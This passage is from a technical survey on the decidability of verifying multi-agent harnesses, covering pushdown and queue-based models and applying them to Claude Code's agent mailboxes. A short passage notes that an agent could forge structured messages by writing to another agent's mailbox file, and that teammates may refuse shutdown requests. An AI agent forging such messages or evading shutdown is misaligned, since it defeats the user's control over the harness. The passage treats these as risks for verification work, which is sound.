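Reachability can still be decidable when agents cooperate closely, if their cooperation is nested too. *Backwards-Reachability for Cooperating Multi-Pushdown Systems* (Köcher and Kuske, 2024) considers a fixed set of agents that form groups. A group works on a task together and may hand subtasks to smaller, separate groups of its members, which work in parallel. The original group continues when all the subtasks are finished.

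A group's task appears as the same entry on every member's stack, and the group can change that entry only when it is on top of all of them. Two agents therefore can't exchange information while either has unfinished work of its own above the shared entry, which is what the author and the editor did with every letter. If a step may also put entries on the stack of an agent outside the group, two agents can simulate any machine with two stacks, and reachability becomes undecidable.

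The check takes polynomial time in the size of the system, but this size includes the number of combined states. Five agents with ten states each have 100,000 combined states. The model suits a small team with fixed roles that repeatedly divides its work and meets again. A system with an open-ended number of subagents would need a different model.

### One task at a time

Some harnesses keep a list of pending tasks and run each one to the end, including its nested calls, before picking another. Tasks may add new tasks to the list and share a finite amount of data. Such systems are called asynchronous programs, and Sen and Viswanathan were among the first to study how to check them. *Context-Bounded Verification of Thread Pools* (Baumann, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) credits Ganty and Majumdar with showing that checking the safety of asynchronous programs is EXPSPACE-complete, as is coverability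 in Petri nets.

When a task ends, its stack is empty and only the change to the shared data and the new tasks remain, so a finite automaton can replace the stack. Suppose a task starts some number of "check" tasks on the way into its nested calls and the same number of "file" tasks on the way out. A finite automaton can't enforce that the numbers are equal, but for safety it doesn't have to. A pending task that the harness never picks has no effect, so the verifier can allow some of the new tasks to vanish. The possible lists are then any number of checks followed by any number of files, which an automaton with two states can produce.

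This works for every context-free language, because its downward closure, the set of all words obtained by deleting letters from its words, is always regular. The automaton for the closure can be large, though. Atig and colleagues describe a pushdown automaton of size *n* + 5 that produces exactly 2^*n* copies of a letter. An automaton for its downward closure needs at least 2^*n* states, which is more than a million for *n* = 20. More compact encodings avoid this growth and keep the whole procedure within exponential space.

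An agent that handles incoming emails one at a time fits the model well, however deeply it delegates while handling each one. If two tasks can run at the same time, the model misses the runs in which one task changes the shared data while the other is still running.

### One nested chain and any number of flat workers

In a common design, one lead delegates through nested calls and waits for them to return, while flat workers run in the background. Unlike the agents in a dynamic pushdown network, the lead and workers may all share marks and locks. The formal model is a pushdown vector addition system, which has one stack plus counters. Whether its reachability problem is decidable was an open question for more than a decade. Bizière and Czerwiński (2024) solved the case of a single counter in *Reachability in One-Dimensional Pushdown Vector Addition Systems is Decidable*. The proof by Guttenberg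 and colleagues covers any number of counters.

Guttenberg and colleagues first let the counters drop below zero, so that integer linear programming can answer the question. They then look for conditions under which a run of this relaxed system can be turned into a run of the real one. The main condition is a nested call that can repeat inside itself, raising the counters before the inner call starts and lowering them after it returns. Nesting this call *k* times adds tokens in proportion to *k* before any of the calls return, which keeps the counters in the original run from dropping below zero if *k* is large enough.

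The repair also requires another repeated call, which corrects the final totals. Its first half may use up tokens that only its second half gives back. If all *k* repetitions are nested inside one another, *k* first halves are open at the same time, and the tokens may run out. Guttenberg and colleagues prove that when a procedure can call itself more than once, the repetitions can form a tree whose height grows only like the logarithm of *k*. A thousand repetitions then leave on the order of ten first halves open at once, so a large enough *k* always works. If a system doesn't satisfy the conditions, the algorithm splits it into finitely many simpler ones and tries again. It eventually stops because a ranking decreases at every split.

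The worst-case time is hyper-Ackermannian. For *d* counters, it is at level ω^(*d*+3) of the fast-growing hierarchy, where the Ackermann function is at level ω. Guttenberg and colleagues cite a conjecture that this bound is optimal, but the only lower bound Bizière and Czerwiński report is the Ackermannian one that already holds without a stack.

Asking only about coverability doesn't make the problem much easier, because with a stack it is as hard as reachability with one counter fewer. Bizière and Czerwiński explain the reduction, which tests whether all the counters can end at zero. The new system guesses a number *N* at the start, puts *N* symbols at the bottom of the stack, and keeps an extra counter equal to *N* minus the sum of the others. At the end, it removes the symbols one at a time, lowering the extra counter by one for each. The extra counter can be lowered *N* times only if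 the other counters are zero.

Xue and Fu (2026), in *On the Reachability Problem for One-Dimensional Thin Grammar Vector Addition Systems*, have since improved the bound for thin systems with one counter. A system is thin if no call can lead to two further calls of its own kind. An agent that hands one remaining part of its job to an agent of the same kind is thin, while one that splits the job in half and delegates each half in turn to such an agent is not. The index *k* of a thin system measures how many calls must be pending at once. Xue and Fu lower the time bound from level 6*k* − 4 to level 2*k*, which for *k* = 3 is from level 14 to level 6. Coverability with one counter is much easier and takes at most exponential space.

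For a harness, the result mainly shows that an exact answer can be computed in principle. A developer who wants a check that finishes in practice would do better to limit the depth of the single nested chain, which reduces the model to an ordinary Petri net.

### Limiting how often agents interrupt each other

The author and the editor switch back and forth for every letter they agree on. If a run may contain only a fixed number of switches, they can agree on only a fixed number of letters, and the construction fails. *Context-Bounded Model Checking of Concurrent Software* (Qadeer and Rehof, 2005) uses this limit to make reachability decidable. It defines a context as an uninterrupted sequence of actions by a single thread, so a run with *k* contexts has *k* − 1 switches. Within a context, a thread may make any number of nested calls.

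Their algorithm stores the set of possible stacks of each agent as a finite automaton. It picks an agent and computes everything that agent can reach alone, including every value of the shared data. For each such value, it picks the next agent, and it stops after *k* contexts. Its running time is at most proportional to *k*³(*N*·|*G*|)^*k*·|*P*|⁵, where *N* reflects the number of agents, |*G*| is the number of values of the shared data, and |*P*| is the size of the system. With ten agents and ten shared values, each additional context multiplies the factor (*N*·|*G*|)^*k* by 100.

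This is an under-approximation, because an error may need more contexts than the limit allows. Qadeer and Rehof describe one such error in a C# transaction manager, where a timer and a client removed the same entry from a list. The program failed only if the two interrupted each other four times at particular points, so an earlier checker limited to two switches couldn't have found it. Wahl describes a method for a fixed number of threads that raises the limit step by step and tries to prove that no further increase can reveal an error. If the proof succeeds, the program is safe for any number of contexts, but the problem is undecidable, so the method can't always succeed.

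When agents share files, the context count should go up only when a different agent starts touching data that the harness or the property depends on. With a fixed set of agents, a step that touches none of this data can move earlier or later in the run without changing what the other agents can do. Three agents that work for an hour in separate folders and then each merge their result into a shared draft therefore need only a few contexts, while two agents that take turns editing the draft, twenty times each, need forty. Reads of the draft count only if the property concerns who has read what.

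In the publishing harness with a background subagent, reaching the error takes three contexts: the lead gets a review, the subagent edits the draft, and the lead publishes.

Qadeer and Rehof also allow agents to start others during the run. They show that *k* + 1 agents are then enough for the check, since at most *k* agents can act in *k* contexts. Atig and colleagues object that limiting the number of contexts also limits the number of agents involved. If a lead starts a hundred workers and each edits the draft once, the limit would have to be more than a hundred contexts. Atig and colleagues instead limit how often each agent may be interrupted, so the total number of switches can grow with the number of agents.

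The check again replaces each stack with a finite automaton for a downward closure. This automaton may lose newly started agents, but it has to keep every interruption, along with the shared data before and after it. A Petri net then counts the agents in each state. The costs vary widely:

| Agents | Limit on interruptions | Cost of checking safety |
|---|---|---|
| fixed number, nested | *k* contexts in the whole run | NP-complete |
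| unlimited, flat, in stages | *K* per agent | NP-complete |
| unlimited, flat | *K* per agent | EXPSPACE-complete |
| unlimited, nested | no interruptions | EXPSPACE-complete |
| unlimited, nested | *K* per agent, for any fixed *K* ≥ 1 | 2EXPSPACE-complete |
| unlimited, nested | *K* per agent, with *K* as a binary number in the input | 3EXPSPACE-complete |

NP-complete problems have solutions that are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can take exponential time to find. Problems in 2EXPSPACE may need memory that grows like 2^(2^*n*), and 3EXPSPACE adds another exponential.

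Atig and colleagues add a further restriction, shown in the second row, that agents run in stages. Agents with the most remaining interruptions run first. The agents they start have one fewer and run only after the first group finishes, and so on. This suits a workflow in which planners finish before writers begin, and writers before checkers. The check remains decidable with nested agents.

*The complexity of bounded context switching with dynamic thread creation* (Baumann, Majumdar and colleagues, 2020) showed that a single interruption is enough to raise the complexity from EXPSPACE to 2EXPSPACE. An interrupted agent keeps its stack while others run, so the stack can serve as a private label. Two kinds of stack entry and a depth of 20 give about a million labels, so even in a harness with a short description, the paused agents can act as the tokens of a Petri net with a million places.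 Limiting the depth doesn't avoid this increase, because the lower bound holds even if the stack is no deeper than the size of the system. Private yes/no variables have the same effect, so a designer should keep the harness's records about each agent few and small.

### A fixed pool with unlimited tasks

Many harnesses limit how many agents run at once but not how many they start in total. In the thread-pool model that Baumann and colleagues studied in 2021, *N* workers take tasks from an unordered buffer. Each task may make nested calls, share finite data with the others, and add any number of tasks to the buffer. Reachability is already undecidable with two workers, so the model also limits each task to *K* interruptions.

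Checking safety is then EXPSPACE-complete, even if *N* and *K* are written in binary, where raising a limit from 10 to 1,000 adds only six digits to the input. This is the same class as for a single worker that runs every task to completion. Without the pool, the problem is 3EXPSPACE-complete. The pool helps because at most *N* tasks are partly finished at any time, so at most *N* stacks can hold private information. The other tasks are waiting to start, so the checker only needs to count them by type.

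The result depends on how the harness passes settings to new agents. If the harness chooses from a fixed list of agent types, each type is one kind of task. If the caller can set separate yes/no options for each new agent, such as network access or write permission, the number of kinds grows exponentially (ten options give 1,024), and the problem becomes 2EXPSPACE-complete.

The result also depends on whether an agent keeps its place in the pool while it waits for other agents. In the model, an interrupted task still occupies its worker. If a harness frees the place of a waiting agent, the number of half-finished agents can grow without limit, and the higher complexities in the table apply. If waiting agents keep their places, all *N* agents may end up waiting for subagents that can't start because the pool is full. A safety check won't report this deadlock unless the verifier includes it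 among the bad configurations.

OpenAI's API feature for multiple agents is close to this model. Claude Code fits less well because resumed subagents can exceed its limit, and a proof that assumes a pool of *N* would not cover those runs.

The limit on interruptions is usually the weakest part of the match, because few harnesses enforce one. Without enforcement, a "safe" verdict covers only the runs that stay within the limit *K*. A harness could enforce the limit by giving an agent exclusive access to the shared data during each session and allowing it at most *K* + 1 sessions. The verdict would then cover every run, and the agents' work on private data could still overlap.

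## Agents that message each other through queues: why there is no general algorithm

Two agents that exchange messages through unbounded FIFO queues can carry out any computation if the harness acts on the messages' types, even if each agent has finitely many stages and never starts a subagent. Undecidability therefore doesn't require nested calls.

### Communicating finite-state machines

Communicating finite-state machines exchange messages from a finite alphabet through FIFO queues. Sending a message adds it to the end of a queue and is always possible. A machine can receive a particular message only if it is at the front of the queue. A configuration consists of the state of each machine and the contents of every queue. When the machines model agents, a state is a stage that the harness distinguishes, and a message represents only the part of the agent's actual message that the harness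 acts on, such as its type.

*On Communicating Finite-State Machines* (Brand and Zafiropulo, 1983) leaves the queues unbounded because a physical limit may be too large to help with checking, and because a protocol should work over channels of different capacities. Both reasons also apply to agents' message queues.

One of their examples translates directly into a lead and a worker. The lead sends "request" and waits for "done". The idle worker either accepts a request, does the work and sends "done", or notices a fault, sends "alarm" and waits for "acknowledged". If the lead sends a request and the worker sends an alarm before either message is received, each agent receives a message that the harness has no rule for. Suppose the designer tries to fix this by letting each agent accept the unexpected message and keep waiting. The lead then waits for "done", the worker waits for "acknowledged",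 and both queues are empty, so neither can continue. No queue in this example holds more than one message at a time, so an exhaustive search finds the deadlock.

### How a queue holds a Turing machine's tape

A Turing machine has finitely many states and a head that reads and writes one cell of an unlimited tape at a time. A queue can store the tape's contents, but an agent can only read the front of a queue, so the agents pass the whole tape around in a circle, simulating one step of the machine per round. Brand and Zafiropulo use this simulation to reduce the halting problem to questions about protocols. The lecture notes in Chennai Mathematical Institute's *Concurrency Theory* (2018) give the construction in detail.

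One agent, the calculator, simulates the machine, and the other, the courier, returns every message unchanged. Each message stands for one tape cell. The message for the cell under the head also carries the machine's state, and the markers # and $ stand for the ends of the tape. The calculator holds a window of three neighbouring cells. When the head is on the middle cell, the calculator applies the machine's rule, which changes at most that cell and one neighbour. Otherwise, it sends the oldest cell to the courier and reads the next one.

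Suppose the tape is 1 0 1, the head is on the 0, and the machine is in state *q*. Its rule for this case is to write 1, move right and enter state *p*. In the table, 0*q* means the head is on a 0 and the machine is in state *q*. Messages are listed oldest first.

| Step | Calculator's inbox | Window | Courier's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | # 1 0*q* 1 $ | empty | empty |
| calculator reads three cells | 1 $ | # 1 0*q* | empty |
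| calculator sends the oldest and reads the next | $ | 1 0*q* 1 | # |
| calculator applies the rule | $ | 1 1 1*p* | # |
| calculator sends its window, then passes on $ | empty | empty | # 1 1 1*p* $ |
| courier returns everything | # 1 1 1*p* $ | empty | empty |

If the head moves onto an end marker, the calculator inserts a message for a new blank cell, so the tape can grow without limit.

The agents themselves stay small. A Turing machine with five states and two letters needs 14 different messages: two letters, ten letter-state pairs, and two markers. The calculator then has at most 14³ = 2,744 possible windows.

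As with the two-counter program, an arbitrary model can stop early but can't make the computation incorrect, so the calculator can reach the "halted" stage if and only if the Turing machine halts.

Reachability is undecidable even for a single agent if it can add messages to a queue that it also reads. A harness that keeps a list of pending tasks can have this problem. In the previous section, checking such a harness was decidable because it could pick the tasks in any order. If it instead runs them strictly in order of arrival, and tasks can share finite data and add new tasks, the list can store a Turing machine's tape. Reachability is then undecidable, even though only one task runs at a time.

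### Deadlock and queue length

Small changes to the construction show that other questions are undecidable too, such as whether a harness can deadlock. *Reachability Problems for Communicating Finite State Machines* (Pachl, 1982) defines a deadlock as a configuration in which every machine is waiting to receive and all queues are empty. Suppose the calculator, once the Turing machine has halted, receives all the remaining messages and sends nothing, so that both agents end up waiting with empty queues. Before that point, some cell is always in a queue or with an agent that is about to send it. The harness can therefore deadlock if and only if the Turing machine halts.

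No algorithm can determine for every harness whether its queues stay below some limit. Suppose the calculator adds one extra blank cell in every round. The queues then grow forever if the Turing machine runs forever and stop growing if it halts, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. For many harnesses, though, the answer is obvious. If an agent can reach a stage in which it may send a message and stay in the same stage, an arbitrary model can send any number of messages before the recipient reads the first, so the queue has no limit.

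### What the proof depends on

The simulation needs unbounded queues, a harness that treats different types of message differently, in-order delivery, and lossless delivery. Removing any one of these makes reachability decidable.

If the harness limits the length of every queue, the system has finitely many configurations, and an exhaustive search can answer all the questions above. The search may still be too large to run. With five message types and at most ten messages, a queue has 12,207,031 possible contents, and two such queues have about 1.5 × 10^14 combinations.

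If the harness handles every message the same way regardless of type, only the number of waiting messages matters, so a counter can replace the queue, as it did for plain text mailboxes.

If messages can overtake each other freely, the calculator can't distinguish the tape 1 0 1 from 1 1 0, because only the number of waiting messages of each type matters. Suresh and Yoshida (2025) note in *Unreliability in Practical Subclasses of Communicating Systems* that this reduces the problem to a Petri net, with one place for each queue and type. Whether an agent can reach a given stage is then a coverability question, which is decidable. If the harness numbers its messages without limit and makes the recipient read them in numerical order, the problem becomes undecidable again.

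**Loss.** If a queue can drop any message without notice, the calculator can't guarantee that the tape is intact. A lost end marker might show up as an error, but a tape of 1 0 1 that loses its 0 looks like a tape of 1 1. The calculator may then halt on a tape the Turing machine never had.

### Why loss makes checking possible

Abdulla and Jonsson (1996) proved in *Verifying Programs with Unreliable Channels* that reachability is decidable if every queue may lose messages at any time and from any position. Their algorithm searches backwards from the bad configurations, like the coverability search for Petri nets. If a bad configuration is reachable when the queue holds some sequence of messages, it is also reachable when extra messages are added anywhere in that sequence, because they may all get lost. The search therefore only has to store sequences that cannot be made by adding messages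 to another stored sequence.

The search undoes the receipt of a message by putting the message back at the front of the queue. It undoes a send by removing the message from the end of the queue. If the message isn't there, the search leaves the queue unchanged, because the message must have been lost after the agent sent it.

Suppose a tester always sends the lead "fail" and then "pass". The harness lets a working lead publish after it reads "pass" but stops it for good after it reads "fail". One branch of the search looks like this:

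| Lead | Tester | Shortest queue | Found by undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| publishing | finished | empty | – |
| working | finished | "pass" | lead receives "pass" |
| working | about to send "pass" | empty | tester sends "pass" |
| working | at the start | empty | tester sends "fail", which gets lost |

The last row is the starting configuration, so the lead can publish if the queue loses messages. With a reliable queue, the lead always reads "fail" first, and the harness is safe. A verifier may use the lossy model for a reliable queue, as with lossy counters, but in this example it would raise a false alarm.

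The search stops because, by Higman's lemma, every infinite sequence of words over a finite alphabet contains a word that can be turned into an earlier one by deleting letters. Higman's lemma is used for queues in the same way that Dickson's lemma is used for the counters of a Petri net.

The worst-case running time is enormous. Even its order of magnitude was unknown until Philippe Schnoebelen proved in 2002 that the problem is not primitive recursive (Chambart, 2011, *On Post's Embedding Problem and the complexity of lossy channels*), so no program can solve it if the number of repetitions of every loop is fixed before the loop starts. Chambart and Schnoebelen (2008), in *The Ordinal Recursive Complexity of Lossy Channel Systems*, then placed the problem exactly at level ω^ω of the fast-growing hierarchy, above the bound for one stack with any fixed number of counters.

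A lossy system can simulate a computation correctly even though its queues can lose messages. It computes a very large number, uses a queue of that length as workspace, and then reverses the first computation. It gets back to its starting values only if nothing was lost, so the successful runs are exactly those without losses. The size of that number limits the simulated computation, which is why the problem stays decidable.

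Typical protocols are much easier to analyse. Abdulla and Jonsson analysed some idealised sliding-window protocols, in which a sender may have several unacknowledged messages in transit, using reasonable time and memory. Chambart reports that forward searches seem to be far more efficient in practice, though they may never stop. He sees little practical value in a guarantee that a search will eventually end, because the worst case is so bad.

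Some questions remain undecidable for lossy queues. No algorithm can decide whether some run passes through a given stage infinitely often, for example whether a lead can keep publishing updates forever. It is decidable whether every run eventually reaches a given stage, but the answer is often no simply because the queue may lose every message. Cécé, Finkel and Iyer (*Unreliable Channels Are Easier to Verify Than Perfect Channels*, 1996) also prove that no algorithm can compute a finite automaton for the reachable configurations, although one always exists. A backward search avoids this problem because it never needs the complete set of reachable configurations.

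### Repeated, inserted and altered messages

Not every delivery fault makes verification decidable. Many messaging services guarantee that each message is delivered at least once, so a recipient may get the same message twice. Cécé and colleagues show that a queue that can repeat messages but never loses them is still as powerful as a Turing machine. The sender puts a separator after every message, and the recipient ignores further copies until it sees the separator.

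A queue is easiest to check if any message may appear in it at any time. An algorithm can then compute all the reachable configurations, and if messages can also get lost, the contents of the queue don't matter. Suresh and Yoshida also consider queues that can change one message into another. If any type can turn into any other, only the length of the queue matters. This case arises when a harness asks a language model to classify incoming messages and the verifier assumes nothing about how it classifies them, since the model could then assign any type to any message.

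| What may happen to messages | Is reachability decidable? |
|---|---|
| nothing, they all arrive in order | no |
| repetition | no |
| reordering | yes, as a Petri net |
| change of type | yes, as a Petri net |
| loss | yes, but not primitive recursive |
| loss and repetition | yes |
| insertion | yes |

Agents can make a lossy connection reliable by resending each message until an acknowledgement arrives. The alternating bit protocol, which Abdulla and Jonsson use as an example, does this with sequence numbers 0 and 1. The model remains decidable because the sender has only one unacknowledged message at a time and the queue can't store a Turing machine's tape.

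### One queue per pair, or one mailbox per agent

Finkel and Lozes (2017), in *Synchronizability of Communicating Finite State Machines is not Decidable*, distinguish systems with a separate queue for each pair of sender and recipient from systems in which each agent has one mailbox for all senders. The two designs are identical when there are only two agents, so the Turing machine simulation works for both, but they allow different runs when there are three or more.

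Suppose a lead agent sends a publisher agent the message "hold" and then asks an editor agent to continue, and the editor sends the publisher "publish". If the publisher has a single mailbox, it reads "hold" first. If it has a separate queue for each sender, it may read "publish" first and publish. A safety proof that relies on the mailbox order therefore fails if a new version of the harness switches to separate queues. The reverse change preserves safety, since every run with mailboxes is also possible with separate queues.

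However, a proof that a system with separate queues cannot deadlock does not carry over to mailboxes. In an example from *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026), a planner sends its plan to a reviewer and an executor, which work in parallel and report to an orchestrator. The orchestrator has to take the reviewer's critique before the executor's result. With separate queues, it can wait at the reviewer's queue. In a single mailbox, the result may arrive first and block the critique behind it. Bollig and colleagues also show that separate queues don't help if the orchestrator polls them and takes the first available message.

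### Which model fits Claude Code's mailboxes

Anthropic documents no reading order for the mailboxes of Claude Code's agent teams, so the verifier starts with unordered delivery. Plain text and structured messages then enter the formal model in different ways:

| Message | Effect in the harness | In the formal model |
|---|---|---|
| plain text to a running teammate | none | left out |
| plain text to a teammate that is no longer running | the teammate runs again | a step that restarts a stopped teammate |
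| plan approval request | ends read-only mode on arrival | a change of the teammate's stage |
| shutdown request | the teammate may exit or refuse | a yes/no mark that a request is waiting |

A verifier who treats a shutdown as final would miss runs in which a later message from the lead restarts the teammate.

A yes/no mark is enough to record shutdown requests because a second request gives the teammate no new options. Each teammate then has finitely many stages. Anthropic sets no hard limit on the number of teammates, so the model is a Petri net that counts the teammates in each stage and has no queue. It leaves out plain-text messages, even those in which a teammate claims to grant permission, because a teammate can't approve a permission prompt for the user.

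The sender can see most losses. Claude Code returns an error to the sender if it can't write a message to the recipient's file. It also removes malformed entries from mailboxes and reports them as errors. But in auto mode, the message classifier can block even a shutdown request. Each mailbox is then lossy, so a safety proof can't assume that a message will arrive.

If an agent can write to another agent's mailbox file with a shell command, and the harness checks only the format of the entries, the agent can forge any structured message. Verification then has to account for every type of message arriving at any time, unless a permission rule or a sandbox protects the mailbox folder.

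Messages still need a FIFO queue if their order affects the property being verified, as it did for the customer-data labels. If a designer adds "grant access" and "revoke access" messages and wants to prove that a worker ends up without access whenever "revoke access" came last, the harness belongs to the class that has no general verification algorithm.

### A queue one message too short

Many checkers avoid the problem by exploring only runs in which no queue exceeds a chosen length. Brand and Zafiropulo point out that such a check covers only the configurations reachable with queues that short. The following example, adapted from Finkel and Lozes, has a deadlock that a checker misses if it limits each queue to one message.

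A lead, a checker and an editor use separate queues for each pair. The lead sends the editor two drafts, sends the checker "go", and waits for "done" from the editor. When the checker receives "go", it sends the editor "close". If the editor reads a draft first, it must read the second draft and then "close" before sending "done". If it reads "close" first, it sends "nothing to edit" and stops.

If every queue holds at most one message, the lead can't send the second draft until the editor has taken the first. By the time the checker sends "close", the editor has already started on the drafts, so every run that continues to the end finishes with "done". With room for two messages, another run is possible:

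| Step | Lead to editor | Checker to editor | Editor to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| lead sends both drafts | draft, draft | empty | empty |
| lead sends "go", checker sends "close" | draft, draft | "close" | empty |
| editor reads "close" and sends "nothing to edit" | draft, draft | empty | "nothing to edit" |

The lead is now waiting for "done", which is queued behind a message the lead can't accept, and no agent will read the drafts. The error appears at a queue length of exactly two. A tool that looks only for deadlocks in Pachl's sense misses the error even at length two, because the queues aren't empty. The verifier should instead search for what Pachl calls a globally blocked configuration, one in which no step is possible, and exclude the intended endings.

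Finkel and Lozes built their original example to refute a published theorem. The theorem stated that if a system sends the same sequences of messages with queues of length one as it does without queues, it also sends those same sequences with queues of any length.

Checking length two as well would not solve the problem in general. If the lead sends *n* drafts and the editor must read all of them before "close", the error first appears at length *n*. No formula can compute a sufficient length from the description of the harness, because searching up to that length would then decide whether the simulated Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

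A search up to length *h* covers every run if the harness makes senders wait when a queue holds *h* messages, but the verdict can change with that limit. In this example, raising the limit from one to two to speed up the agents introduces a deadlock into a harness that had passed its check.

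## Choosing a restriction on messaging that makes checking possible

An algorithm can check agents that use unbounded queues if their conversations follow a suitable pattern. The verifier also has to confirm that they follow it, by testing the harness for the pattern or making the harness enforce it. The patterns below assume a fixed set of agents, each with finitely many stages except where nested calls are involved.

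### Queues that stay short

Even if a harness sets no limit on its queues, a checker can test whether any queue ever exceeds a given length *h*. It searches the configurations with at most *h* messages per queue and looks for one in which an agent can send to a queue that already holds *h* messages. If there is none, the search has covered every run. With five message types, a queue of up to three messages has 156 possible contents, so testing small limits takes little computation.

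Many harnesses have no such limit. A lead may send a reviewer a hundred comments before the reviewer reads the first. If the reviewer had read each comment on arrival, each agent would still have taken the same steps in the same order. Two runs are causally equivalent if each agent takes the same steps in the same order in both. Blaise Genest, Dietrich Kuske and Anca Muscholl call a system existentially *k*-bounded if every run is causally equivalent to one in which no queue ever holds more than *k* messages. The definition is useful only for runs that finish with empty queues, since reordering can't remove messages that are never read.

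The lead and the reviewer are existentially 1-bounded, so a checker can look only at runs with at most one message per queue, if the property doesn't depend on the order of steps that different agents take independently. According to Finkel and Lozes, Genest and his co-authors proved that an algorithm can decide whether a system with separate queues is existentially *k*-bounded for a given *k*, if the system cannot deadlock. The deadlock condition matters because in the previous section's harness with two drafts and a "close" message, every run that finishes is equivalent to one with at most one message per queue, yet the harness deadlocks when a queue holds two.

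### Taking turns

Cécé and Finkel (2005) call a two-agent system half-duplex if at most one of its two queues holds messages at any time. A lead that sends a reviewer a draft and any number of comments, then waits for the verdict, fits this pattern if the reviewer reads everything before answering. A harness can enforce the pattern by refusing a send while the sender's own inbox holds a message, as long as the check and the send happen in one step. This rule would have prevented the request and the alarm from crossing in Brand and Zafiropulo's protocol.

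*Towards Generalised Half-Duplex Systems* (Di Giusto, Germerie Guizouarn and Lozes, 2021) reports that polynomial time is enough to decide whether two agents are half-duplex and, if they are, whether they can get stuck and whether their queues are bounded. The Turing machine simulation fails for half-duplex agents because the simulating agent has to send the first cells of the tape while the rest is still in its inbox. A half-duplex agent has to empty its inbox before sending, so it would need to remember the whole tape, which it can't do with finitely many states.

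With three agents, reachability can be undecidable even if each pair takes turns. Suppose the calculator sends its cells to one courier, which passes them to a second courier, which returns them to the calculator. Each pair uses only one direction, so no two agents send to each other at the same time, but the tape still circulates. Cécé and Finkel also considered allowing only one non-empty queue in the whole system at a time. This keeps reachability decidable, but it rules out most parallel work.

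Di Giusto and colleagues propose a pattern that suits larger groups. A system is greedy if every run is causally equivalent to one in which agents read each message either immediately after it is sent or never. A run can be tested with a graph that has a node for each message and an arrow from message *x* to message *y* if some agent handles *x* before *y*, or if both go through the same queue and *x* goes first. The run is causally equivalent to one of the required kind exactly if the graph has no cycle. Two reviewers who each send a critique before reading the other's produce a cycle, because each critique has an arrow to the other.

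If a system isn't greedy, it has a run that follows the greedy pattern until the last step, when an agent receives a message late. A finite automaton can search for such a run. It needs to store only the agents' stages, which queues hold unread messages, and the one message that an agent will receive late. For *p* agents with a description of total size *n*, the test takes time proportional to *n*^(*p*+2), apart from factors for the number of queues and message types. For *n* = 100, this is 10^10 with three agents and 10^24 with ten. The time to check whether a greedy system can reach a given stage has the same exponent.

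Greedy runs can leave any number of messages unread, so this check finds the deadlock that the search with one message per queue misses. In the run that reaches the deadlock, the checker and the editor read "go" and "close" immediately, while the drafts stay in their queue. If each agent has a single mailbox, a harness can guarantee that a system is greedy by making every agent empty its mailbox before sending anything.

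### Messages that flow one way

Suppose a researcher sends findings to a writer, the writer sends drafts to a checker, and the checker sends approved text to a publisher, and nobody sends anything back. With a separate queue for each pair, a system is greedy if each connection carries messages in only one direction and the connections form no cycle when their direction is ignored. The verifier can check this from the harness's rules about who may message whom. However, this restriction prevents agents from sending feedback. If the checker can return comments to the writer, the two have the queues they need to simulate a Turing machine.

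When agents can make nested calls, reachability is undecidable even for two agents connected by a single one-way queue. In the section on parallel call stacks, the author and the editor used a shared slot to agree on every action. A queue can replace that slot if the author sends its actions through it and the editor reads each one in the middle of its own nested calls.

Verification becomes decidable if agents read messages only when they have no unfinished calls, and if each agent receives from only one sender. Whenever an agent sends a message, the recipient can handle it immediately, with its calls stacked on top of the sender's. The recipient finishes those calls before it reads again, so one stack is enough for the whole system. If a recipient never reads again, its remaining steps can wait until the end. With ten agents of five stages each, the resulting pushdown system has about 9.8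 million control states. Without the one-sender condition, an agent could read alternately from two recursive senders and compare their messages letter by letter. Verification would then require solving the undecidable problem of whether two context-free languages share a word.

Salvatore La Torre, P. Madhusudan and Gennaro Parlato (2008) and Alexander Heußner and colleagues (2012) studied recursive agents with queues. According to Finkel and Lozes, both groups proved that, under various assumptions, reachability is decidable if the number of switches between agents is limited.

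### Working in rounds

Peer agents often work in rounds, in which each sends its comments and then reads what the others sent. *On the Completeness of Verifying Message Passing Programs under Bounded Asynchrony* (Bouajjani, Enea and colleagues, 2018) formalizes this pattern. It calls a system *k*-synchronizable if every run is causally equivalent to a sequence of phases, each with at most *k* sends followed by the receipt of messages from the same phase. A message still unread at the end of its phase is never read. If five agents each send a critique to every other agent, *k* = 20 is enough for a round.

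The pattern excludes the earlier example in which a publisher with separate queues reads the editor's "publish" before the lead's "hold". Because of that order, these two messages and the lead's request to the editor have to share a phase. But the editor must read the request before it can send "publish", and a phase allows no sends after a receipt. The system is therefore not *k*-synchronizable for any *k*, although each queue holds at most one message.

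*On the k-synchronizability of systems* (Di Giusto, Laversa and Lozes, 2019) corrected errors in the 2018 proofs. Messages on a common cycle of arrows have to share a phase. The original algorithm measured the longest cycle that visits no message twice, but overlapping cycles can force more messages into one phase than any single such cycle contains. The paper gives a run in which five messages must share a phase but the longest such cycle has only four, so the original algorithm would have accepted phases that were too small.

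The other error concerned mailboxes. An unread message blocks everything behind it, including messages that other agents send after hearing from its sender. The old algorithm missed some of these dependencies, so it could report configurations that the system never reaches. The corrected algorithm stores, for each mailbox, two sets of agents whose later messages may be stuck. This gives at most 2^18 combinations (about 262,000) for three agents and 2^50 for five.

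The patterns also differ in whether an algorithm can find the limit by itself. *Synchronisability in Mailbox Communication* (Di Giusto, Laversa and Peters, 2024) collects the results for unknown limits. The table combines them with the computational complexity results above.

| Pattern | Test for a given limit | Test whether some limit works | Safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| every queue holds at most *h* messages | finite search | undecidable | finite search |
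| existentially *k*-bounded | decidable without deadlocks | undecidable | finite search |
| half-duplex, two agents | polynomial time | no limit needed | polynomial time |
| greedy | polynomial time for a fixed number of agents | no limit needed | polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| one-way connections without cycles | read off the harness's rules | no limit needed | as for greedy systems |
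| *k*-synchronizable | decidable | decidable for mailboxes | decidable |

Benedikt Bollig and others published a common explanation for many of these results in 2021. We can draw a run as a graph, with a line of steps for each agent and an arrow for each message. The Turing machine simulation produces a grid-like graph, with a row for each copy of the tape and a column for each cell. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and large grids have high treewidth. Reachability is decidable for a class of runs if the class can be described in monadic second-order logic, which can refer to sets of steps, and if a variant of treewidth stays below a fixed limit for every run in the class. *A partial order view of message-passing communication models* (2022) extends this method to other ways of delivering messages.

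The size of the rounds matters for the same reason. *Weakly synchronous systems with three machines are Turing powerful* (2023) proves that if a round may contain any number of messages, three agents with separate queues can produce arbitrarily large grids, and reachability is undecidable. Mailbox systems are easier to check. *An automata-based approach for synchronizable mailbox communication* (2024) shows that deciding whether a mailbox system keeps to such unlimited rounds is PSPACE-complete, so the test needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

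### A published test that was wrong

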